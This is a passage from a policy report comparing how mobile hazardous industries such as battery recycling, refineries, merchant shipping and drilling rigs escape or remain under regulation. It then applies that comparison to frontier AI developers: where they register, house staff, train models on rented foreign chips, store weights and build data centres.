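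The Basel Convention limited where the batteries could go. It generally bars its members from trading hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement. The United States never ratified it and had agreements to export such waste only to Canada and Mexico, so Mexico was the only developing country open to American recyclers. Some new investment also stayed in the United States. In June 2009, months after the stricter limit took effect, the car-parts maker Johnson Controls announced a recycling plant in South Carolina, the country's first new one in twenty years.

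The World Bank's 2020 *World Development Report* concluded that strict environmental rules had not driven polluters to developing countries on a large scale. Tanaka and colleagues present battery recycling as a counterexample, but they accept that it may be unusual, since few industries combine high pollution costs with inputs and products that are so easy to transport.

### From emissions to accidents

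These studies measure the cost of limiting emissions, which differs from the burden of a safety plan. Smoke that drifts over a neighbouring town costs a smelter's owner nothing unless a regulator or court intervenes, but an explosion destroys the owner's own plant, so the owner would pay for some precautions without any rule. A safety rule therefore adds less than the total cost of safety. But an authority that can reject a safety plan can also keep a finished plant idle for months, and a survey of pollution spending would not count the cost of that delay.

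Ederington and colleagues thought their reasoning would hold for any regulation, and proposed health and safety standards as a subject for later research. An industry that is immobile under pollution rules should also be immobile under safety rules, because rebuilding a refinery abroad costs the same whichever rule its owner wants to escape. The researchers' estimates of how much trade responds to each extra dollar of cost don't carry over to safety rules in the same way.

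The Bhopal disaster seems an obvious example of a company taking a dangerous process to a country with weak safety rules. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide held 50.9%.

Union Carbide appears to have built its Bhopal plant mostly to serve the Indian market. The plant made Sevin, an insecticide, for Indian farmers. India's industrial policy pressed foreign companies to manufacture in the country instead of importing, and generally let a foreign parent keep a majority stake only if the business brought in advanced technology or exported much of its output. Union Carbide did not close an American plant to open the Indian one. It made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, before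 the disaster and resumed production there afterwards.

Weak oversight better explains how the company ran the plant. Sales had fallen far short of expectations, the plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff and maintenance. On the night of the leak, the refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical cool was switched off and the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was disconnected. Union Carbide maintained that a saboteur had started the reaction by letting water into the storage tank, but sabotage would not explain why the safety equipment was out of service. An authority with the power and expertise to hold the company to a safety plan could have ordered the plant to stop until the equipment worked.

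The Bhopal plant could not be moved, but most of its parent company Union Carbide's wealth was outside India. An American court sent the victims' claims to India in 1986, and Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. Because the plant was losing money, threatening to close it would have given a regulator little leverage over Union Carbide.

### California's refinery closures

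The owner of a plant that can't be moved can also shut it and supply the market from elsewhere, as two oil companies did in California. In October 2024 Phillips 66 said it would close its Los Angeles refinery, and in April 2025 Valero said it would idle, restructure or stop refining at Benicia, near San Francisco. The two plants made up about 18% of the state's refining capacity. Phillips 66 stopped processing crude oil in October 2025, and Valero began shutting down its crude units at the end of January 2026.

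California had recently tightened its control over refiners. A 2023 law, SB X1-2, allowed the California Energy Commission to cap refiners' margins on gasoline and penalise profits above the cap. A second law, AB X2-1, allowed the state to set requirements for fuel inventories and to make refiners secure replacement supplies before maintenance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two days before Phillips 66 announced its refinery closure. Valero's chief executive called California's regulatory environment "the most stringent and difficult of anywhere else in North America".

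The energy economist James Bushnell thinks the profit rules may well have finally led companies that already faced declining demand to close refineries. His *Big Oil's Billion Dollar California Oopsie* (2026) also notes that Valero's West Coast refineries cost about $8 a barrel to operate, almost twice as much as its Gulf Coast plants. The California Senate Environmental Quality Committee's background material for a hearing, *Environmental Impacts of and Considerations for Refinery Closures* (2026), summarises a Stanford policy brief that does not include the profit cap among its five causes: the depletion of California's oilfields, falling gasoline sales, falling fossil diesel sales, consolidation in the oil industry and greater availability of imported fuel.

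Marathon stopped refining petroleum at Martinez in 2020, three years before the first profit law, and refineries have also closed in Australia, Europe and Texas. So regulation probably hastened the two recent closures more than it caused them. But policy is also partly responsible for several of the other causes, since California has spent decades encouraging drivers to use less petroleum.

According to *Senate Bill 237 Assessment*, a report for the Energy Commission (Keates and Gee, 2026), both companies planned to keep supplying California with imported fuel after closing their refineries. Phillips 66 is also working with Kinder Morgan on a pipeline to bring in fuel from other states. In 2025, imports met about 20% of California's gasoline demand, a record, and much of the state's imported fuel came from Asia and the Pacific Northwest.

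Imported gasoline still has to meet California's fuel specification, but the risk of a fire or explosion during refining has moved to places where California's inspectors have no authority. Bushnell finds that the premium for gasoline in Los Angeles over the Gulf Coast rose by only about 4 cents a gallon after the closures, because imports were already setting the price.

#### What the state conceded

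Five days after Valero's announcement, Newsom told the Energy Commission to work more closely with refiners. At the end of August 2025 the commission voted to set aside the profit penalties for five years. Reuters' *California sets aside penalties for high refinery profits* (2025) quotes the commission's staff as saying that the state needed to slow the loss of supply. The commission had never imposed a cap, so the vote removed only the threat of one. It kept working on the inventory and resupply requirements, but by February 2026 it had put neither fully into effect.

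The legislature made it easier to drill for oil. Many Californian refineries were designed for the state's own heavy crude, most of which comes from Kern County, where litigation had held up drilling permits. SB 237, which Newsom signed in September 2025, ended that litigation by declaring the county's environmental review sufficient until 2035. State officials can now rely on that review to issue up to 2,000 new drilling permits a year, and more if the Energy Commission finds a need. Separate limits on drilling within 3,200 feet of homes and schools stayed in force. By the end of March 2026, the state had issued 192 permits for new wells under the law, and companies had drilled one of those wells.

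These concessions did not keep the Benicia refinery open. On an earnings call in July 2025, a Valero executive acknowledged that the state genuinely wanted to avoid the closure but said no solution had materialised (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, after the August vote and the September law, Valero confirmed that it would idle the refinery and import gasoline. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom’s statement on Valero’s Benicia refinery update* (2026) welcomed the plan as better than a complete exit from the Northern California market. Keates and Gee credit the state's engagement for the companies' continued presence. That is possible, though an oil company with storage tanks, contracts and customers in California would have had good reason to keep selling there anyway.

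The concessions make more sense as an offer to the remaining refiners. Each closure makes the next one more worrying for the state, so two departures strengthened the position of companies that had not threatened to leave. Keates and Gee describe concessions on profits and the supply of crude, but they insist that owners must maintain their refineries properly until the last day of operation. They cite a refinery in Philadelphia that closed in 2019 after a corroded pipe, about fifty years old, caused a major explosion. An owner planning to close has less reason to replace such a pipe, and a government anxious about fuel supplies is less willing to order a shutdown.

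Both sides decided without knowing that a conflict in the Middle East would sharply raise refining margins in 2026. Bushnell estimates that the two closed refineries would have earned $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion above their operating costs by the end of September, about half in the third quarter. He calculates that they would have roughly broken even in 2020, 2021 and late 2024, so closing them was not obviously foolish at the time.

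By one estimate, the state's concession was also expensive for drivers. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated that a penalty on high margins could have returned at least $1.4 billion to California drivers in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *California refinery closures cut fuel capacity by 17%, EIA says*. The Energy Commission cautions that this margin doesn't measure refiners' profits. The estimate also depends on the remaining refineries staying open under the penalty, which the commission had doubted when it voted for the delay.

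## Ships and drilling rigs as mobile hazards that are still regulated

Governments hold most merchant ships to common international safety standards, even though a shipowner can sail away from an unwelcome regulator or file paperwork to change the country whose law governs the ship. Some owners have found ways to avoid these standards, but merchant shipping shows that safety regulation can work without a fixed site.

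### Choosing a flag

A merchant ship takes the nationality of the country that registers it, known as its flag state, and that country's law applies on board wherever the ship sails. Some countries register only ships whose owners have a real tie to the country. Open registries accept foreign owners with few such conditions, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". An owner choosing between registries compares fees, taxes, crew-hiring rules and how often foreign inspectors are likely to stop a ship under each flag.

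Ships are now largely registered outside their owners' countries. In January 2025 Greek owners controlled 5,124 vessels, of which only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to the newspaper To Vima. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists Greece, China and Japan as the largest shipowning countries at the start of 2026, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as the largest registers. Those three registers hold about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong*, from the Company of Master Mariners of Australia. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, puts the ten largest open registries' share of the fleet at 55%, with Liberia alone at 18.1%.

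The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state the main responsibility for a ship's safety. The flag state must ensure that a qualified surveyor examines each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, that the ship is seaworthy, and that its officers and crew are competent. Another treaty lets the flag state delegate the surveys to "recognized organizations". These are mostly classification societies, which are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and charge a fee to check that ships meet them.

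A registry can detain a ship that breaks the rules or strike it off the register, but then it loses a paying customer, who can apply to another registry. Changing flag to escape a rule is regulatory arbitrage in Fleischer's narrow sense, because the hull, the cargo and the route can stay the same.

### Inspection in port

Countries can also set conditions for foreign ships that enter their ports, a practice called port state control. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates this work among the maritime authorities of Canada and 26 European countries. These authorities suspended another member, Russia, in May 2022.

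The authorities first select ships for inspection by risk, using factors such as the ship's type and age and the records of its flag, its classification society and the company that manages it. A low-risk ship can go two to three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is due for one about every six months. To count as low-risk, a ship must fly the flag of a state that is on the Paris MoU's white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

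Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains how a flag gets onto that list. The members treat a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick and allow for chance. If inspectors have examined a flag's ships N times in three years, the flag makes the white list when its detentions stay below roughly

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

Liberia's ships had 276 detentions in 6,319 inspections from 2023 to 2025, below its limit of 408. A similar formula with the signs reversed sets the black-list threshold. Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, above its threshold of 15. Flags between the two limits go on a grey list.

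Once a ship is in port, an inspector goes aboard and checks its certificates and condition. In 2025 inspectors found at least one deficiency in 60% of 16,474 inspections. Fire safety accounted for about 17% of all deficiencies, and faulty fire doors were a frequent problem.

If a deficiency is serious enough, the authority detains the ship until the owner fixes the problem, or lets it sail only to an agreed repair yard. The Paris MoU recorded 688 detentions in 2025, or 4.18% of inspections, which is well above the rate before the pandemic. It could not trace the increase to any one kind of deficiency.

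The last step is a ban from the members' ports. The members issued 19 bans in 2025 and 45 over three years. Of those 45, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 followed a ship's failure to call at the agreed repair yard, and one was for sailing while under detention.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are all on the white list, although Panama is fairly close to the limit. Their status doesn't prove that port inspections made their ships safer, but the list gives large registries a reason to care about safety, because a bad record exposes their customers to more inspections and costly delays. An owner who trades with Europe therefore has a reason to avoid the weakest flags, even if registering with them is cheaper. Owners who trade in Asia face similar checks. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the Tokyo MoU's members carried out 35,546 inspections on 19,980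 ships in 2025.

### Mobile rigs in British waters

Britain's offshore rules apply a stricter test to mobile drilling rigs than port inspectors apply to ships. Under regulation 18 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the owner of a non-production installation may not move it in British offshore waters to operate it there until the authority has accepted its safety case. The owner must submit the safety case at least three months before the move, unless the authority allows a shorter period.

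The regulations define the owner as the person who controls the rig's operation, so a foreign flag doesn't exempt the owner. The owner must also give the authority an address in Great Britain and keep the current safety case both there and on the rig. A rig that has worked safely off Brazil for ten years still has to satisfy the British authority before it drills in the North Sea.

The rule applies only in British waters, so the owner of the semi-submersible rig that left the UK market could still offer it elsewhere without an upgrade. An oil company that wanted to drill under the British seabed had less choice, because it needed a rig with an accepted safety case.

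### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well, about 40 miles off Louisiana, set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and oil and gas flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A South Korean shipyard had built the rig to meet US Coast Guard requirements, among others, because the original plan was to register it in the United States. Instead, it flew Panama's flag until December 2004 and the Marshall Islands' flag after that.

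The Marshall Islands, as the flag state of the Deepwater Horizon, was responsible for the rig as a vessel, including its structure, crew and lifesaving equipment. The United States, as the coastal state, had sole authority over the drilling. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) stresses this division but notes that a coastal state may add its own requirements for the vessel. The report attributes the disaster to a loss of well control, caused partly by departures from plans the American drilling regulator had approved. That conclusion suits the Marshall Islands, which did not regulate drilling, but the US Coast Guard also traces the sinking to the blowout.

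The United States had used its authority over the vessel sparingly. In 2002 the Coast Guard decided that the Marshall Islands' standards for rigs were generally equivalent to its own and to international ones, and it began accepting the Marshall Islands' safety certificates as evidence that a rig complied. The Coast Guard's yearly examination of a foreign rig consisted mainly of checking certificates, testing safety devices and watching emergency drills. The Marshall Islands, in turn, relied on two classification societies for its surveys and audits.

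The Deepwater Horizon's certificates were all in order when it exploded. Yet the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes an audit that same month that found severely corroded electrical equipment and no proper system for tracking equipment in areas where flammable gas might collect. Some gas detectors were out of service or set not to sound an alarm. The report concluded that the Marshall Islands had "effectively abdicated its vessel inspection responsibilities" by delegating all its inspections without sending its own officials to check. It also found U.S. oversight of foreign rigs too limited to ensure safety.

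*U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action* (Papavizas, 2011) reports that the Coast Guard's Commandant rejected the conclusion that the Marshall Islands had failed to ensure the rig complied with the applicable requirements. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a rig can meet the paperwork requirements and still be badly maintained.

The United States still had power over the rig despite its foreign flag. BP's lease was for a piece of the American seabed, so any rig that drilled there had to meet American conditions. The government could have demanded something like a British safety case or inspected the vessel more thoroughly, but it chose to trust another country's certificates.

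### Ships that avoid inspection

Port state control gives an owner a reason to follow the rules only if the ship needs to return to port, and a ship on its way to the scrapyard does not. Shipping Telegraph's *321 ships were sold to scrap yards in 2025, NGO reports* (2026) says that 214 of the ships scrapped in 2025 went to beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, where workers cut them up. These ships made up more than 85% of the tonnage scrapped worldwide. Eleven workers died in South Asian yards that year and at least 62 were injured.

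EU law requires ships under a member state's flag to be recycled at an approved yard, but an owner can escape that duty by changing the ship's flag before its final voyage. Owners commonly switch to registries with little oversight, such as those of Comoros, Palau, and St Kitts and Nevis, according to *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform. All three flags are on the Paris MoU's black list. Blacklisting would be a serious drawback for a ship that was going to trade with Europe again, but it matters little on a one-way trip to Bangladesh.

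The NGO Shipbreaking Platform wants to put responsibility on the countries that control shipowners, according to The Maritime Executive's *NGO Shipbreaking Platform Reports on 2025 and Calls for More Regulation* (2026). An owner's headquarters is harder to move than a ship's registration, though layers of shell companies can make the owner difficult to identify.

The "shadow fleet" also has hidden owners. It consists of hundreds of ageing tankers that have carried Russian oil in defiance of sanctions since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By July 2026 the EU had imposed sanctions on nearly 700 vessels, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*. Many of these tankers pass close to European coasts without calling at a port there. The Paris MoU admits that such ships fall outside its regular inspection system, even though they may be substandard.

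An inspector can learn little about the tanker Midag from its papers. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) traces it to a Russian oil terminal in May 2026, when it was called Midas and flew Panama's flag. Later that month the United States sanctioned it for carrying Iranian crude. By July it had a new name and a false Zimbabwean registration. Its listed owner has changed from a Marshall Islands company to a Liberian one, and a shipping database lists no liability insurer. If it spilled its cargo, a coastal state might have trouble finding anyone to pay.

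Normally only the flag state has jurisdiction over a ship on the high seas, but the Law of the Sea lets a warship's crew board a vessel they suspect has no nationality. An EU naval mission boarded the tanker Midag in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026, confirmed that its flag was false and let it go. On 1 December Spanish commandos boarded another tanker, Soufia 1, off Oman. It also sailed on after they found that it had no flag.

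One reason for these releases is that the Mediterranean mission has no port of its own. The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026) reports that the mission depends on individual EU countries to take in detained tankers and bear the cost. In 2025, 442 of the nearly 600 tankers then under EU sanctions passed through the mission's area. Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, told The Insider that most of the ships that European countries detained resumed their voyages after days or weeks, so Russia faced delays and higher costs but kept exporting.

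Some governments have gone further. In June 2026 Royal Marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) describes this as Britain's first seizure of a shadow fleet tanker.

Shadow tankers still use ports, since they have to load oil in one country and deliver it in another. But Russia wants to sell the oil and its customers want to buy it, so neither has much reason to hold up a tanker over a false flag or a missing insurer. A scrapped ship also ends up on a beach where some government has full authority over it. A regulator can therefore control a mobile hazard that has to enter its jurisdiction, if the government there is willing to use its authority.

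### What an AI developer has to come to

A developer's place of incorporation is something like a ship's flag, and a law that also applies to out-of-state developers, such as New York's RAISE Act, is closer to port state control. The nearest equivalents to a port are probably the data centres where developers train and run their models and the markets where they find paying customers, though neither works quite like a port.

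A tanker has to arrive at a port to deliver its cargo, and an inspector there can check its fire doors. A model running in a Norwegian data centre can answer a question from Paris in seconds, without any equipment or staff entering France. French officials could test the model through the same connection as any customer, and might learn a good deal about what it will and won't do. They could not learn much that way about how well the developer protects the model from theft, or what its staff do when an internal test goes wrong. For that, they would need documents, or access to premises that may be in another country.

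A port authority that detains a ship can also impose a loss far larger than its country's share of the ship's revenue, while a market regulator that can only block an AI service can't. Suppose a ship and an AI service each earn a tenth of their revenue from one country. If the country detains the ship for a month, the ship earns nothing anywhere during that time, but blocking the AI service for a month takes away only a tenth of its revenue. A fine based on worldwide turnover, like the one in the EU's AI Act, makes up some of the difference, provided the regulator can collect it from a company that may have few assets in its territory.

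The British rule for rigs would be even harder to copy. The authority can insist on approving a safety case before drilling starts because a company that wants the oil under British waters has to drill there. A developer that wants to train a frontier model needs a lot of electricity and many chips, but it doesn't have to use them in any particular country.

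## Which parts of AI development can cross a border

A frontier developer can register in Delaware, employ its researchers in San Francisco, train a model in Texas and answer users from a data centre in Norway. It can move one of these without the others, so leaving a jurisdiction could mean anything from filing a form to closing a laboratory. The times in this table are rough estimates and assume the company already has a place to move to.

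| Part | What moving it involves | Time | Main cost | Would the regulator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Registering under another state's or country's law | Weeks to months | Legal fees, sometimes tax | Yes, from public filings |
| Headquarters | Moving executives to a new main office | Months | Offices, and staff who refuse to go | Yes |
| Research staff | Persuading people to move, or hiring elsewhere | Months to years | Lost researchers and lost time | Yes, but gradually |
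| Training run | Finding chips elsewhere and sending the data there | Weeks if chips are free to rent | Rent, and idle chips at home | Only if someone has to report it |
| Weights | Copying a file | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | Probably not |
| Servers that answer users | Copying the model to other data centres and redirecting traffic | Hours to weeks if chips are free | Rent, slightly slower answers | Often not |
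| Investors | Raising money elsewhere | Months | Possibly worse terms | Usually, for large deals |
| Customers | The developer can't move them, only stop serving them | Days | Their revenue | Yes |

### Legal seat and headquarters

A company's legal seat is the state or country where it is registered. The law there mostly governs relations between directors and shareholders, while safety and environmental rules usually depend on where the company operates or sells.

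California kept a good deal of the work when Tesla and Oracle moved their headquarters to Texas. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, but it kept building cars in Fremont, California, under that state's rules, and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. It remained a Delaware company until after the move, and its shareholders voted to transfer its legal seat to Texas in June 2024, after a Delaware judge had struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Oracle, a software company, moved its headquarters from Redwood City, California, to Austin in 2020 but let many employees choose where to work.

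OpenAI's leaders reportedly considered a similar move in 2025, when the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* relays the newspaper's report that they had discussed leaving if the state obstructed the restructuring. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

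Moving its headquarters probably wouldn't have got OpenAI out of the review. The nonprofit at the top of the company was already a Delaware corporation, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's Attorney General was also conducting her own review, which lasted more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

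OpenAI may have dropped its threat to leave before the negotiations ended. According to a later Wall Street Journal account relayed by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bonta that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. It is unclear whether the earlier talk of leaving had influenced Bonta.

In a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025) in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. This is weaker than the "commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" that Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) he had secured. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. Bonta can go to court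 in San Francisco if he thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement, but he has no explicit veto over a move. The memorandum doesn't mention where OpenAI trains its models.

Other terms matter more for safety. The memorandum records that a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must tell the Attorney General before materially changing that power. Bonta could ask for such terms because OpenAI wanted him not to oppose a transaction. This gave him something closer to the offshore regulator's power of refusal than anything SB 53 provides.

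### Research staff

The memorandum also attributes much of OpenAI's growth to the talent and ideas available in California. Both signatories had reason to flatter the state, but companies often act as if location matters to researchers. In December 2024 OpenAI opened an office in Zurich to hire three Google DeepMind researchers based there. Meta hired all three about six months later.

A developer can open an office where researchers already live more easily than it can get its existing staff to move abroad, since anyone who refuses to move can join a rival nearby. Staff could also refuse a move from California to Texas, but they would not need new visas for it.

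### Training on rented foreign chips

A developer can move a training run without moving the people who manage it. In the best-documented case, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia by late 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times. The Irish Times carried the report as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which says offshore training increased steadily after the United States moved in April 2025 to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China.

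The companies typically exploited a gap in American export controls by leasing capacity from data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. Guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirms that suppliers already needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. But as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the user no hardware, software or technology. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy there, which is regulatory arbitrage in Fleischer's narrow sense.

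The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of the year, with roughly three-quarters of that share coming from Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports the estimate, which covers all computing, not just the training of frontier models.

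Data can be harder to move than the work itself. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) summarises reports that Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there. Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models at home when using a local client's data. The Financial Times' sources said DeepSeek, an exception to the move offshore, trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the export bans.

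These companies went abroad for better chips, and none is reported to have done so to escape a safety rule. Better chips probably matter far more to a developer than not having to write a safety framework. The case shows that training can move, but it is much weaker evidence of what a safety rule would do.

#### Who can inspect the run

When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, Malaysian officials can enter the data centre. Chinese officials keep their authority over the company and its engineers, but can't enter the building. The United States has no inspectors there either, though it can put conditions on the supply of American chips.

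A large training run is hard to hide from someone who is looking, because it uses scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which regulators can track (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The data centre's operator also knows who is paying, but a regulator in another country may not know unless the operator has to report it. In August 2026 an American agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

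The United States has since tried to close the gap. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than a frontier developer would use.

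Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when a data centre's customer trains models for a Chinese company. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

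Chinese companies anticipated a crackdown. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that, before the rule appeared, some had contacted foreign data centres about reserving chips. The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it when the rule came out.

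### One training run at several sites

A developer can also divide a single training run between distant data centres. In one common method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange their changes and average them.

This exchange can take a long time. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, the numbers set by training, each stored in two bytes. Sending them all over a link of 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, their chips sit idle about 94% of the time. Exchanging changes only every 500 steps cuts the idle time to about 3%, but the sites' copies of the model drift apart in between, which can make the training less effective.

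In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tested a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips communicate infrequently during training. Eight groups communicated 500 times less often than normal and produced models about as good as those trained the usual way, though the models were tiny by frontier standards. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold.

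Large companies have spread training across their own sites at a greater scale. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and in late 2025 Microsoft connected a site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that both could work on the same training run. Microsoft's approach is a poor way to become mobile because it needs dedicated fibre between two enormous buildings, which makes a developer depend on more fixed sites.

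Dividing a training run among several sites doesn't help much with avoiding the law either. The total number of operations stays the same, so the whole run still counts towards a training threshold. The new American export rule also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a whole. If every site holds a full copy of the model, the developer has to protect each copy from theft, and officials in any host country might be able to demand access to one.

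### Weights and the servers that run them

A finished model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, can be sent abroad in about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second. The original stays where it was, so a regulator at home may not notice the transfer. If the regulator later orders the developer to withdraw the model, a copy in another country may go on running.

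Some developers release their weights freely, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been widely adopted by developers outside China. But weights are useless without chips to run them, and serving millions of people takes a great many chips. The United States created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce the rule containing it, and removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

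A developer with spare chips in several countries can redirect its users from one data centre to another fairly quickly. Alibaba and ByteDance already serve overseas customers from Southeast Asia. Serving users is also harder to monitor than training. Large, identifiable customers book long training runs, whereas a deployed model receives a huge volume of small requests, many from other software (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

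The location of these servers matters more if developers improve results by using more computing power for each answer. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a system that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than experimental. If they are roughly right, though, a developer could stay below the EU's training threshold and do much of the remaining computation wherever it had chips.

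### Between states and between countries

Within the United States, a developer can move almost everything except its customers, though its research staff are the main obstacle to moving. It can change its legal seat or headquarters in months and train its next model in whichever state has the chips. A state regulator therefore can't rely on a developer's location to keep authority over it, although many of these moves would leave the developer's duties unchanged.

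Model weights and the servers that run them move between countries most easily, followed by training runs. The legal seat, headquarters and researchers are much harder to move, even without the barriers that American law adds. An American headquarters can also make it easier to get chips abroad. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new export rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if monthly reports are filed.

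An American developer that wanted to avoid a domestic rule on training would most likely keep its laboratory in California and train its next model abroad. This would divert new investment, and the developer could make that choice again for every model, whereas a refinery's owner makes it once in several decades. Officials at home could still question the researchers and demand the company's test results, which make up much of a safety framework. They would find it harder to check whether the foreign data centre protected the model's weights as the company had promised in its framework.

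## Data centres, power supply and chips as fixed anchors

A developer that trains its next model abroad still needs enormous buildings, as much electricity as a city uses and hundreds of thousands of chips. Each of these could be an anchor, meaning an asset or dependence that makes leaving a jurisdiction costly or slow. If a developer is tied to its data centre as firmly as a platform is to its oilfield, the authorities where the data centre stands should be able to bargain with the developer much as HSE does with platform operators.

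### What a frontier training site needs

A training site needs chips connected closely enough to work together on one calculation. One of Nvidia's standard racks from 2024 holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of a hundred American homes. Copper cables connect the chips inside the rack, while switches and optical fibre connect the racks. Air alone can't carry away such concentrated heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips and cool it outside. Some cooling systems evaporate a lot of water. Closed loops use much less water but can need more electricity.

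The research group Epoch AI estimates each site's "IT power", the electrical capacity available to its computing hardware, from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its database of sites give these as the five largest in November 2026:

| Site | Location | Owner or operator | IT power |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
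| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 MW |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to a site's IT power. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. More power doesn't always mean more computing capacity, since Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but about a third more capacity.

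### Two years to build, up to seven to connect

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network take about 150 days once the roof is on.

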